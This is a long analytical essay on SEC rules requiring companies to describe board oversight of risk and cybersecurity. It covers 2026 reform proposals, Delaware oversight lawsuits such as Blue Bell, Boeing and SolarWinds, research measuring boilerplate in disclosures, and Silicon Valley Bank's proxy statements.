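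Risk factors are also a poor substitute because critics find them generic too. The Chamber calls them "a prime example" of information overload and says that a significant portion of them is boilerplate. Under Item 105, companies disclose their material risks and largely decide for themselves what those are, which is already close to the principles-based model that the reformers prefer. The SEC would be moving cybersecurity into a longer section that draws the same criticism as the current one.

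The Chamber proposes a safe harbor from lawsuits for companies that fail to mention generic events that could hurt almost any business. It would also treat risk factors as statements about the future, not the present. This might shorten the lists of risk factors, but it would not protect a company that writes that its audit committee reviews security reports every month, because that is a claim about the present. Lawyers would still prefer the vaguer "regular reports." The five associations' fallback request, a safe harbor for forward-looking cybersecurity statements, would have the same gap.

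Reformers have some evidence that general requirements can produce specific answers. The American Bar Association's committee quotes the SEC's finding in 2020 that such rules had led companies to discuss in detail how COVID-19 affected their cash, supply chains and workers. But the pandemic changed many companies' finances within weeks, and investors were demanding an explanation. A board's routine supervision of risk rarely affects the year's results, so companies are under much less pressure to describe it. The committee also accepts that some comparisons between companies call for detailed requirements.

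Supporters of the rules can agree that the answers are generic and conclude that the SEC should ask harder questions instead of cutting the requirement back. Harder questions have drawbacks, as the meeting count example suggests. But the SEC never tried the more demanding version it proposed in 2022, which matters when judging whether this kind of disclosure can inform investors.

The argument about clutter is weaker for large investors, who use software to read filings, as CalPERS told the SEC. Individual shareholders have more reason to care about length, but a few paragraphs on risk oversight add little to a proxy statement that may devote dozens of pages to executive pay.

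Cost is a weak argument against Item 407(h), given the SEC's estimate of about $1,500 per filing. The Chamber and the American Securities Association point out that the United States has roughly half as many public companies as in the 1990s, and blame regulation for at least part of the decline. But the economists Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa, in *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (2019), linked part of it to changes in the 1990s that made it easier for private companies to raise money without listing. Disclosure rules as a whole may well deter some companies from listing, but $1,500 a year is unlikely to.

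### Where reform stands in December 2026

By early December 2026, the SEC had not published a proposal aimed at Item 106 or Item 407(h). Its proposals concerned related rules, although one would withdraw a third requirement to describe how a board oversees a risk.

On January 13, Atkins opened a review of Regulation S-K and asked the public to comment by April 13 on how to amend it. The review did not itself change any rule. Jones Day reports that Moloney wanted data on compliance costs and specific edits to the regulation's text.

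Gibson Dunn's *Key Current Securities and Governance Issues for Boards of Directors* (2026) describes four proposals the SEC published in May. One would let companies report their results twice a year instead of quarterly, and another would make it easier for listed companies to sell new shares. A third would raise the size at which the full requirements apply from $700 million to $2 billion of shares held by outside investors. About 19 percent of public companies would be above the new threshold, compared with 35 percent above the current one. Uyeda had argued in January that investors would lose little from a change on this scale, because the largest 20 percent or so of companies account for almost 93.5 percent of the value of publicly held shares.

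Companies below the new threshold would no longer have to hold advisory votes on executive pay or have an outside auditor assess their financial controls. Gibson Dunn's summary of this relief does not mention either board-oversight rule. Neither rule currently exempts small companies, so moving below the threshold would not by itself release a company from them.

The fourth May proposal would rescind the climate disclosure rules the SEC adopted in March 2024 by a 3–2 vote. Those rules would have required companies to disclose figures on greenhouse gas emissions and describe any board oversight of climate risks. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) notes that the board requirement would have applied whether or not the risks were material to the company, as the board paragraph of Item 106 does for cyber risks. No company ever had to comply. The SEC suspended the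 rules in April 2024 while opponents challenged them in court, and in March 2025 it stopped defending them. The court then put the case on hold until the agency reconsidered the rules or resumed its defense. The public could comment on the proposal until August 3, 2026.

The SEC's reasons could also matter for the other two rules. It now argues that Congress limited mandatory disclosure to matters central to a company's business or finances, and that corporate governance belongs mainly to state law. It cites *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990), in which a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule on shareholders' voting rights. That rule restricted what companies could do, whereas Item 407(h) and Item 106 only require them to describe what they do. The SEC also cites a 2024 decision that is closer to a pure disclosure case, against Nasdaq rules requiring companies to disclose their directors'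 race, gender and sexual orientation.

Item 407(h) has a stronger legal basis than the climate rules. The SEC says Congress asked for information about directors and management when it wrote the securities laws. The description that Item 407(h) requires also appears in the proxy statement, which Congress covered in a separate provision on shareholder voting. Item 106 is more open to legal challenge because it singles out one risk and appears in the annual report, as the climate disclosures would have.

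In September the SEC proposed to end the rule on shareholder proposals. On November 13 it proposed requiring most companies to report pay in detail for two executives instead of about five (SEC, 2026). The November proposal would also revise Schedule 14A and Form 10-K, which govern where the two board descriptions appear, but leave Items 407 and 106 unchanged. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

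Gibson Dunn had expected a broader proposal on Regulation S-K before the end of the year. It had not appeared by early December, and both rules still require companies to describe their boards' oversight in their next annual reports and proxy statements.

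## The case that the disclosure works through boards and courts

Some defenders of the two rules would keep them even if the descriptions are boilerplate. They think the descriptions are still useful because the board has to have some arrangement before the company can describe it, and because a court can later compare the description with what the directors did. Uyeda complained that Item 106 indirectly compels companies to change their practices, an effect these defenders expect and welcome.

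### How a duty to describe can change conduct

Suppose the imaginary manufacturer is preparing its first Item 1C. Its lawyer must describe who on the board oversees cybersecurity and how the directors learn about the risks, and discovers that no committee has the job and nobody briefs them. The company could truthfully publish that, but a majority of the directors would have to sign the 10-K containing it. Adding cybersecurity to the audit committee's duties and inviting the head of security to its next meeting would take a few weeks. The published text would then look like everyone else's, but the board would have a committee responsible for cybersecurity and a briefing on it, both of which it lacked before.

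Economists call such changes the real effects of disclosure, to distinguish them from its effects on what investors know. The clearest examples come from rules that make companies publish countable facts. For instance, late reports of insiders' trades became rare after Item 405. Since 2010, listed companies have also had to include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports, although a federal agency already published the same records. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared these mines with mines outside the rule in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017). Safety citations and injuries fell by roughly a tenth at the listed companies' mines, and output per worker fell slightly. Because the violations were already public, the improvement probably came from executives and investors paying more attention to them.

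The evidence from mines only partly applies to board oversight. A mine owner improves the published safety number mainly by running a safer mine, but a board can improve its published description by creating a committee that accomplishes nothing.

### Whether boards changed after the rules

Nobody has cleanly measured what either rule did to boards. Simply counting risk committees before and after Item 407(h) took effect would mislead, because five months later, in July 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required large bank holding companies to set up such committees.

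The effect of Item 106 on boards' oversight of cybersecurity is also hard to isolate. Almost all Fortune 100 companies reported a focus on cybersecurity in their proxy statements before the SEC adopted the rule. Since 2001, federal regulators have required the boards of national banks to oversee information security and receive a report on it at least once a year. New York's financial regulator issued similar rules in 2017. Companies also react to attacks. Well before Item 106, the software maker SolarWinds added cybersecurity to one committee's charter in April 2019, then created a separate technology and cybersecurity committee in January 2021, weeks after discovering that hackers had got into its product.

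A better test would compare US companies with Canadian companies that file on Form 40-F, which Item 106 does not cover. If committee assignments and reporting lines changed at the same pace in both groups after 2023, the rule probably did little to cause the changes. The comparison would still be imperfect, because many Canadian companies have American investors and advisers who expect the same practices.

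For *Inexpert Supervision*, their study of how boards oversee cybersecurity, Lowry, Vance and Vance examined a random sample of 1,000 proxy statements. Only 14.7 percent of the companies disclosed a director with cybersecurity or related skills, while all of them disclosed a financial expert. Since 2003 the SEC has required companies to say whether their audit committee has a financial expert and, if it has none, explain why. That rule may explain much of the gap, but stock exchanges also require audit committees to include someone with financial experience. The SEC proposed a similar disclosure of cybersecurity expertise in 2022 and then dropped it, so nobody knows whether disclosure alone would have led boards to add cybersecurity experts.

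### What happens in the briefing

The same researchers looked at what directors do once the committee and the briefing exist. They held 41 interviews with 38 people: 20 directors, 11 executives responsible for cybersecurity and 7 senior consultants. Five of the directors had worked in cybersecurity. Participants recommended others to interview, and the researchers stopped when new interviews gave them no new ideas. In three cases they interviewed both a director and the security chief who reported to that director's board.

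All the boards received reports from their chief information security officer, at intervals ranging from every two months to a year, although the law did not require most of them to. A first version of the study was circulating by 2021, two years before the SEC adopted Item 106, so the arrangements that companies now describe in Item 1C were already common among these boards. That fits the view of some experts that the rule mainly formalizes what companies already had in their internal documents.

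The researchers distinguish substantive oversight, which independently checks the managers, from symbolic oversight, which has the right form but little effect. They conclude that boards without an expert mostly provide the symbolic kind, even when they perform the same activities and mean well. Directors without a background in the field asked questions such as "How are we doing?" or asked about an attack they had seen in the news. Some worked from lists of questions published by a directors' association. One security chief gave the board a list of questions to ask.

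A director's expertise sometimes changed what a company did. A director who had worked as a chief information officer persuaded one board to commission an independent review of its security. The company's security chief said the review would not have happened without the director, and credited the director with making the team measure its own progress. At another company, a director without such expertise met the security managers every two months with the same intention. The chief information officer there described those meetings as three to four hours of training for the director.

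The participants disagreed according to their backgrounds. The table gives the share in each group who answered yes.

| Question | Directors without expertise | Directors with expertise | Executives and consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does expertise substantially affect directors' questions? | 23% | 100% | 92% |
| Is it a concern that security chiefs filter their reports? | 39% | 80% | 75% |
| Is expertise needed for effective oversight? | 33% | 80% | 75% |

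The researchers also surveyed 33 other security chiefs, whose median estimate was that 40 percent of their profession filter reports to make themselves or their superiors look better.

These results are participants' opinions, which *Inexpert Supervision* acknowledges may be self-serving. People who sell or manage cybersecurity have reason to think that boards need more of it, and directors without expertise have reason to think they do well without it. The study did not check whether companies with expert directors suffered fewer attacks. Still, the accounts of meetings are detailed, and in several of them security chiefs described weaknesses in their own reports.

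For the real-effects argument, the study suggests that a rule can fairly easily get a board to hold a briefing, but that making the briefing useful is much harder.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Defenders who put more faith in courts start from Delaware law, which governs directors' duties at the two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies incorporated there. The state's Court of Chancery set out a duty of oversight in its 1996 *Caremark* decision. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important risks to the board, and then to monitor it. They breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up any such system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings, or "red flags."

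Shareholders usually enforce the duty through a derivative suit, which they bring on the company's behalf, with any proceeds going to the company. Normally the board decides whether the company sues. Shareholders can take over that decision only if they give specific facts showing that at least half of the directors could not make it impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves. Most large companies' charters also protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness. Shareholders therefore have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

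For years almost no such suit got past a motion to dismiss. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court revived *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a suit over the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. Inspectors had been finding problems at its plants since 2009. The managers knew, but according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards*, the information never reached the board. The court inferred bad faith from gaps in the board's oversight. Midpage's case summary, *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, lists three: the board had no committee for food safety, no procedure for regular reports on it, and no discussion in its minutes of the repeated positive tests for listeria.

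The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) applied the same reasoning to the two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner, which killed 346 people. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the suit because the shareholders had alleged enough facts to suggest that Boeing's board had no way of monitoring airplane safety and didn't start monitoring it even after the first crash. Boeing later settled for $237.5 million, as JD Supra reports, and agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. The SEC's rules are not designed to bring about such changes in a board's expertise.

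In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against SolarWinds's directors over a cyberattack. Hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to the company's main product, exposing up to 18,000 customers, and its shares lost almost 40 percent of their value. For the purposes of the motion to dismiss, Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months before the attack was discovered. One of the two committees responsible for the subject had heard a single briefing on it, in February 2019, and had planned another that never took place. The company had also used the password "solarwinds123" until an outsider pointed it out.

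Glasscock nevertheless dismissed the case. The committees existed and functioned, one had been briefed, and nobody claimed that the directors had heard about the password. He thought their conduct was "far from ideal" but considered it careless, and the charter excused carelessness. He also doubted whether the duty covers business risks at all when the company has broken no law. The companies in *Marchand* and *Boeing* were subject to safety regulations, whereas SolarWinds was the victim of a crime. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in May 2023 for the reasons he gave, according to SC Media (2023).

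### What the filings contributed and what the minutes contributed

Public descriptions of risk oversight played almost no part in the two suits that survived. Blue Bell is privately owned, so it files neither a proxy statement nor a 10-K. The case against its directors relied on internal documents, and the lawyers Mentzel and Barney stress how much weight the court gave to what was missing from the minutes.

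Shareholders of a Delaware company can demand such documents before they sue, under Section 220 of the state's corporation law. If the minutes leave something out, the court may conclude that it never happened. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) reports that the court in the Boeing case thought it reasonable to infer that exculpatory information missing from the documents "does not exist." The public statements that hurt Boeing's directors were made to journalists. After the second crash the lead director, David Calhoun, said the board had responded quickly and actively, and Zurn treated the shareholders' evidence that this was untrue as a further sign of bad faith.

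In the SolarWinds case the filings helped the directors. The company had stated in several proxy statements that one of the two committees monitored its cybersecurity plans and policies. Glasscock cited this as a sign that the board had delegated the job, which counted against the claim that it had no oversight system. A reader of those proxy statements would have learned which committee was responsible, but not that it had discussed the subject with managers only once in more than two years.

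The SEC's rules helped the shareholders in one respect. Glasscock called cybersecurity "mission critical" for online service companies, a term from *Marchand*, partly because the SEC had imposed disclosure obligations on boards' oversight of it. But he held that the SEC's 2018 guidance governed what companies disclose, not how they manage cyber risk, so a board that managed it badly had not broken the law. Item 106 is a binding rule, unlike the guidance, but his reasoning seems to apply to it, because it also leaves companies to manage the risk themselves.

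The published description may become more useful to shareholders if they lose access to internal documents. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) reports that Delaware has passed legislation restricting this access, partly in response to the growing number of oversight suits, and that the state's Supreme Court was considering in February 2026 whether the legislation was constitutional. If a filing names the responsible committee, shareholders at least know whose minutes to ask for.

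### Suing over the description itself

Shareholders can also claim that the description was false. Rule 14a-9, the SEC's antifraud rule for proxy statements, prohibits statements that are materially false or misleading, including those that mislead by omission. Many courts require only negligence, so shareholders need not show that the directors lied. But they must show that the vote the proxy statement asked for was an essential link in causing the loss, which is difficult when the vote was a routine election of directors.

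Shareholders of Wells Fargo cleared these hurdles. In 2016 the bank admitted that its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission. The shareholders alleged that the directors had known of warning signs for years, yet the proxy statements described how the board and its committees oversaw risk without mentioning the practice. In 2017 Jon Tigar, a federal judge in California, allowed most of the suit to proceed, including the claim about the proxy statements. He did not require a specific false sentence, because the directors were asking for votes based on their oversight while allegedly aware of a large failure in it. The bank's insurers later paid $240 million to settle the suit.

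Boeing's shareholders brought a similar claim, that its proxy statements had misled them about the board's oversight of the 737 MAX. The appeal was about where they could sue. Boeing's bylaws let it insist that derivative suits go to Delaware's courts, which cannot hear claims under the federal proxy rules. In *Seafarers Pension Plan v. Bradway* (2022), a federal appeals court in Chicago refused to enforce the bylaw because doing so would have ended the claim. The next year, the federal appeals court in San Francisco enforced a similar bylaw at the clothing company Gap, in a suit about statements on diversity. In the western states, a company with such a bylaw can therefore block these claims without having to defend what its proxy statements said.

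When courts do examine the wording, they usually reject claims based on general statements, because such statements hardly change what investors believe. The health insurer Cigna had written that it had policies and procedures to comply with the applicable rules, and regulators then found serious failures in its Medicare business. A federal appeals court in New York held in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) that no reasonable investor would treat such generic statements as a guarantee of compliance. Goldman Sachs had told investors that it had "extensive procedures and controls" for conflicts of interest. In 2021 the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider how generic a statement is when they judge whether it affected the share price, and in 2023 the appeals court ended the class action against Goldman, partly because the statements were so generic.

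In October 2023 the SEC itself sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, one of the three managers who had briefed the board committee in February 2019. It alleged that Brown had warned in internal presentations that the company's critical assets were very vulnerable while the company told the public otherwise. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer, in New York, dismissed most of the case. He thought the risk factors in the company's SEC filings had warned investors adequately, and that the press releases and blog posts were too vague to sue on. He let the agency proceed over a statement on the company's website, which made concrete claims, such as about passwords and access controls, that internal documents appeared to contradict. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case for good, saying the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court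 decided whether the website statement was fraudulent.

No SEC rule required SolarWinds to publish that statement. It was the most detailed description of the company's security and the only one that left SolarWinds exposed in court. Engelmayer treated the vaguer text in the company's filings as sufficient. A lawyer drafting another company's Item 1C would likely conclude that vaguer text is safer.

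### Careful boards and vague lawyers

Directors worry about personal liability. *The Importance of Board Member Actions for Cybersecurity Governance and Risk Management* (2023) quotes one as saying that "boards are freaked out." The worry may be exaggerated. The first trial of a *Caremark* claim, against Blue Bell's directors and officers, was held in early 2026, and its former chief executive testified that the board met monthly and kept detailed minutes. After the testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable and proof of bad faith as "seemingly insurmountable." Settlements are large, including $111 million at the drug distributor Cencora and $190 million at Meta, but insurers may pay much of the bill, as they did at Wells Fargo.

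Fear of liability may also do little to improve oversight by directors who lack expertise. *Inexpert Supervision* found that such directors already believed their briefings and questions amounted to effective oversight. The researchers therefore doubted that stronger incentives would help much, since people who think they are doing a job well do not change their approach when the penalty for doing it badly rises. Fear of liability could still get a negligent board to hold its first briefing, which is roughly what *Marchand* requires.

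The two kinds of lawsuit also push companies in opposite directions on what to write down. Delaware's courts infer from thin minutes that directors did nothing, so lawyers advise boards to record their discussions carefully. Courts hearing securities cases dismiss claims about general statements but let claims about specific ones proceed, so lawyers advise companies to publish little. The safest approach for a company is to keep full minutes privately and mention only "regular reports" in its 10-K. Its board may well supervise risk better than it would without the threat of a lawsuit, but investors cannot see the evidence.

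A more specific disclosure requirement could have helped SolarWinds's shareholders. If the company had claimed in its proxy statements that the committee reviewed cybersecurity every quarter, the claim would have been false, and the shareholders could have alleged the violation of law that Glasscock found missing from their case. Item 106 now requires companies to describe how the board is informed about cyber risks, and a company that falsely claims quarterly briefings breaks the securities laws. But the SEC decided not to require companies to disclose how often these briefings happen, so a company in SolarWinds's position can name its committee and say that managers brief it without disclosing that they did so only once.

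## What companies have written under the 2009 rule

Companies have published Item 407(h) descriptions every year since 2010, which is enough text to test the complaint that they are boilerplate instead of relying on lawyers' impressions. Researchers compare the texts with software or read proxy statements against a checklist.

### How researchers measure boilerplate

The most direct measure is the similarity between two companies' texts. The simplest version divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. Here are two invented statements:

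- The audit committee oversees risk and receives regular reports from management.
- The audit committee oversees risk and receives nine reports annually from Dana Cole.

The first statement has 11 distinct words and the second has 13. They share nine: the, audit, committee, oversees, risk, and, receives, reports, from. Together they have 15 distinct words, so the similarity is 9 divided by 15, or 60 percent. Identical texts score 100 percent.

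Researchers comparing texts often give rare words more weight or look for whole phrases, because almost any two texts share "the" and "and." In a 2017 study of 10-Ks filed between 1996 and 2013, Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence looked for four-word phrases that appear in a large share of other companies' filings. They found that the reports had grown longer and more standardized, and repeated more of the previous year's text.

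Researchers measure year-to-year change by running the same comparison on one company's text in successive years. If the second company writes "eight" instead of "nine" next year, 12 of 14 distinct words still match, for a score of 86 percent. By that score the edit looks minor, although the number may be the most useful word in the sentence. A high score is also hard to interpret because a board whose arrangements haven't changed has no reason to describe them differently. Still, changes can be informative. Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen found in *Lazy Prices* (2020) that shares of the companies that changed their financial reports most later did worse than shares of those that changed them least, apparently because investors were slow to notice the changes.

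Specificity is the number of names, numbers and dates per word. The first invented statement has none, and the second has two ("nine" and "Dana Cole") in 13 words.

A third company might write, "Directors supervise key exposures through periodic updates by executives." This statement shares no words with the first, so their similarity is zero, yet it is just as vague. Measuring specificity would detect the vagueness. But a company can raise its specificity by naming its auditor or the city where the board meets, and no program checks whether a statement is true or whether a company with a weak board could have written it too.

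### What large companies disclosed from 2010 to 2025

The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte made the first counts of what companies disclosed, within months of the rule taking effect. It read 398 proxy statements that S&P 500 companies filed between February 28 and July 1, 2010. According to the magazine CFO, 22 percent mentioned that the chief executive was directly involved in risk management, and 35 percent described risk oversight as being in line with the company's strategy. Eleven percent described the board's part in setting the company's risk appetite, meaning how much risk it is willing to take, and 1 percent mentioned the "tone at the top."

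Deloitte's *Less Than One in Four Proxy Disclosures From Standard & Poor's 500* reported that 36 percent of energy and resources companies disclosed a risk committee of managers, nearly twice the usual rate. Deloitte was encouraged that companies were not all taking the same approach. It also wanted them to write more, but it sells risk management advice, and Item 407(h) does not require companies to discuss any of these topics. The low percentages mainly show that most companies disclosed only what the SEC required in the first year.

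Deloitte repeated the exercise in 2011 and 2013 with a smaller group, the S&P 200. *Risk Intelligent Proxy Disclosures* (2013) reported that 91 percent of companies disclosed that the full board is responsible for risk, and that more companies than before described what managers do. Deloitte saw a steady upward trend, but the 2010 figures are a poor baseline because the sample changed. The 91 percent is also less impressive than it looks, because a board is ultimately responsible for the whole company and almost any company could truthfully make that disclosure.

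By 2025 the largest companies' descriptions had "largely settled into a standard format," Shaughnessy (2025) wrote in *A Revamp of Risk Oversight Disclosures*, a review for the proxy-design firm Labrador. The format includes a grid showing which committee oversees each risk and what managers do, and a description of enterprise risk management, the process by which a company identifies and ranks its main risks. According to Morrison's (2026) summary of the review's figures in *Risk Management & Oversight Disclosure*, three-quarters of S&P 100 companies used a grid or other graphic, 70 percent had a passage on the board's role in overseeing environmental, social and governance matters, and 56 percent gave an overview of the risk management process.

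A grid is easier to read and compare than three paragraphs. It shows which committee to ask about a risk, but not how the committee spends its time.

### Comparing the text with private governance scores

Counting the topics in companies' disclosures cannot show whether companies that write more have better oversight. That requires an independent measure of oversight, and there is little research on the question. Beasley, Branson and colleagues (2020) knew of no earlier empirical evidence on it when they wrote *Are required SEC proxy disclosures about the board's role in risk oversight substantive?*, although the rule was ten years old.

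The researchers took their measure from S&P, the credit-rating agency. When S&P rates a company's debt, its analysts meet managers and can see board agendas and minutes. They judge eight management factors and seven governance factors, then grade the company strong, satisfactory, fair or weak. A strong grade requires at least five positive management factors and no negative factors in management or governance. S&P does not publish the grades, but it gave the researchers the 2015 grades on condition that they not identify individual companies.

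The researchers compared 81 strong companies with 81 satisfactory and 81 fair ones from the same industries. Two of the researchers read each company's Item 407(h) description and recorded which of 11 elements of good practice it mentioned. The table shows six of these. The last column uses the method applied earlier to invented sentences. It gives the probability an investor would assign to a company being strong after reading the element, if the investor had first thought the company equally likely to be strong or satisfactory.

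| Element in the description | Strong | Satisfactory | Fair | Belief that the company is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board is responsible for risk oversight | 94% | 88% | 89% | 52% |
| A board committee has the job | 53% | 47% | 48% | 53% |
| A particular manager leads risk management | 21% | 19% | 14% | 53% |
| Managers have their own risk committee | 28% | 14% | 11% | 68% |
| Particular managers are responsible for particular risks | 17% | 9% | 5% | 67% |
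| The board receives a report on the top risks | 72% | 46% | 48% | 61% |

The groups barely differ on the elements closest to the rule's wording, which are the board's responsibility and its use of committees. They do differ on how managers organize the work and what managers report, which the SEC does not require companies to disclose under Item 407(h).

Strong companies mentioned 4.6 of the 11 elements on average, against 3.5 for satisfactory companies and 3.6 for fair ones. Their descriptions were also longer, with a median of about 355 words against roughly 280 in each of the other groups. When the researchers allowed for size, debt and other financial differences, each additional element multiplied the odds of being strong instead of satisfactory by about 1.4. Length added no further information once they accounted for the number of elements.

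This is the best evidence that Item 407(h) descriptions can inform readers, but it has limits. In the main sample, the number of elements did not reliably separate fair companies from strong or satisfactory ones. Beasley and colleagues suspected this was because the fair companies were much smaller, and the link between elements and grades was stronger in a subsample of 33 companies of similar size. They dropped the weak grade because only seven companies in it had usable data, so their study cannot show what badly governed companies write, which a worried shareholder would most like to know. S&P's analysts also read proxy statements, so the descriptions may have influenced the grades, although an S&P representative told the researchers that the risk oversight text was only a minor input. The grade also covers management as a whole, so a well-run company may simply employ people who write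 better proxy statements.

The researchers concluded that the SEC was right to leave the content open, because strong companies used the freedom to distinguish themselves. That works only if weaker companies don't copy them. The data are from 2015, before large companies settled on a standard format. More than half of the S&P 100 now include a passage on the risk management process, so including one probably reveals less than it did then.

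### The SEC staff's letters in 2022

The SEC's staff eventually responded to the similarity of these disclosures. Cicely LaMothe, then acting deputy director of the division that reviews filings, said that Item 407(h) descriptions often varied little across industries and risk profiles, according to Covington's *SEC Staff Seeks Enhancements to Governance and Risk Oversight Disclosures* (2022). Between August 31 and September 30, 2022, the staff wrote to at least 27 companies of different sizes and industries. One was the payments company Fidelity National Information Services, as Corporate Board Member's *New SEC Letters Prove Agency Is Serious About Transparency* reports.

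The letters asked for much more than the rule's 36 words on risk. Many asked about leadership, such as when a company would consider giving one person the posts of chair and chief executive, and whether the lead independent director could override the chief executive on risk matters. On risk oversight itself, Orrick's *Comment Letter Trend* (2023) lists these questions among the most common:

- whether the board looks at short-term, intermediate-term or long-term risks, and whether it applies different standards to them;
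- whether the company consults outside advisers to anticipate threats, and how often it reassesses its risks;
- how the board works with managers to identify emerging risks;
- whether there is a chief compliance officer, and to whom that person reports;
- how risk oversight fits with the company's disclosure controls, the procedures that bring important information to the people who prepare its filings.

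*Corp Fin Comments* (2022) quotes a letter that asked a company to explain why its leadership structure suited it by addressing "your specific characteristics or circumstances." The rule already requires that explanation, but it does not mention time horizons, outside advisers or compliance officers. Staff members said the letters were not meant to create new obligations, according to Crowe's *SEC focuses on Item 407 board governance disclosure*, and LaMothe called the comments "guideposts."

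The staff asked for changes in future proxy statements, so companies did not have to correct earlier ones. Several companies replied that they had noted the comments and would expand their descriptions. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of their descriptions before and after the letters, so it is unclear how far they kept that promise. The largest companies' descriptions in 2025 were fuller than the ones Deloitte read in 2010, but they had been growing for years before the letters.

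The letters may also have encouraged a new set of standard answers. Orrick advised all companies, including those that had received no letter, to consider addressing the staff's questions. Most large companies can truthfully give the same answers, such as that they consult outside advisers and have a chief compliance officer. LaMothe had said the comments were not a blueprint for disclosure, but lawyers who want to avoid a letter next year have a reason to treat them as one.

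### What studies of risk factors add

Researchers have studied the risk factors in the 10-K, which the SEC has required since 2005, far more closely than companies' descriptions of how their boards oversee risk. Those studies are the nearest large body of evidence on whether mandatory risk disclosure informs readers.

Early results were favorable. John Campbell and colleagues (2014) counted risk-related words and found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that companies gave more of the text to the kinds of risk they were exposed to. Investors also appeared to use the information, because risk measures inferred from share prices moved with what companies disclosed. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu (2016) used software that recognizes names, places, dates and amounts of money to score how specific the text was. Share prices reacted more strongly to more specific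 risk factors, and analysts were better able to judge how risky those companies were.

Anne Beatty, Lin Cheng and Haiwen Zhang (2019) found that markets reacted to unexpected risk disclosures before the financial crisis, but much less during and after it. They attribute the decline to companies listing immaterial risks for fear of lawsuits.

Later reviews by Deloitte and the University of Southern California fit that account. *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis* (Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi) examined three years of reports from 440 S&P 500 companies after the SEC tried in 2020 to make the risk factors section shorter and less generic. The section's average length rose from about 12 pages to 13.5. Nearly a third of the companies grouped risks under the heading "general risk factors," although the SEC discourages including risks that could apply to any company. Two years later, the fifth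 review in the series, *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), found few changes after a year of upheaval in trade and politics.

The finding on specificity probably applies to Item 407(h) disclosures too, since specific statements also did better than long ones in the comparison with S&P's grades. The decline in informativeness could also occur in these disclosures, because the same lawyers write both texts and start each year from the last version.

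Companies have more legal incentive to add to their risk factors, though, because courts treat a risk factor as a warning that protects the company. Another sentence about directors gives no such protection, which may help explain why risk factors run to 13 pages and the description of board oversight to about 300 words. Market tests are also harder to apply to the oversight description. It appears in a proxy statement with news about pay, elections and shareholder proposals, so nobody could attribute a change in the share price to that one paragraph. Researchers can compare risk factors with later losses or lawsuits, but there is no similar public record of how well a board supervised.

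Risk factors also do not make up for thin descriptions of board oversight. Before Item 106 applied, all 440 companies discussed cybersecurity as a risk, but only about a dozen mentioned there how their directors oversee it.

### Silicon Valley Bank's proxy statements

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology start-ups and invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank on March 10. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that the bank's board and managers had failed to manage its risks. The parent company, SVB Financial Group, had filed a draft of its annual proxy statement in the week before the closure.

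SVB's description of its risk oversight was good by the usual measures. In its *2023 Proxy Statement* (2023), the company explained that the board approved a statement of its risk appetite every year and oversaw risk both directly and through a Risk Committee, which covered strategic risk and the company's risk culture. The description includes at least five of the 11 elements on the checklist that researchers compared with S&P's grades, more than the average strong company mentioned in 2015. The passages on risk culture and strategic risk were new in 2023, so the description would have scored higher just before the bank failed than a year earlier.

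Federal Reserve supervisors, who could see inside the bank, gave a different account. Treliant's *Silicon Valley Bank Review* quotes their finding that the board and its committees had not "sufficiently challenged management" on the risk information they received. The supervisors also found that the Risk Committee relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the performance of the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk management. The company had written that its pay committee worked closely with the Risk Committee on that review, which could be true even if the Risk Committee relied on the chief executive's judgment.

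The post of chief risk officer was also vacant for eight months. In its *2022 Proxy Statement* (2022), SVB wrote that the chief risk officer reported directly to the Risk Committee and, for administrative purposes, to the chief executive. The same sentence appeared in 2023 with one extra "to," so the two versions score 100 percent on the simple similarity measure. The officer stepped down on April 29, 2022, and the company announced a successor only on January 4, 2023, according to Fox Business' *Silicon Valley Bank had no official chief risk officer ahead of collapse*. The sentence was accurate in both filings, but a reader comparing them would not have known that nobody held the job for most of the year between them.

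The company disclosed the vacancy in the executive pay section of its 2023 filing, where it gave the date the chief risk officer had stepped down and reported that talks about the change had begun in early 2022 (SVB, 2023). It had not mentioned the change in the governance pages of its 2022 proxy statement. Companies must promptly report the departure of certain top officers on Form 8-K, but this rule covers a chief risk officer only if that person was in the latest pay table, and SVB's was not. She first appeared in the table for 2022, the year she left. Under the pay reform that the SEC proposed in November 2026, a company that had to report on only two executives would probably not have to include such an officer.

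The other possible warning was that the Risk Committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven in 2021. The rule on meeting counts does not cover risk committees, so SVB gave this figure voluntarily.

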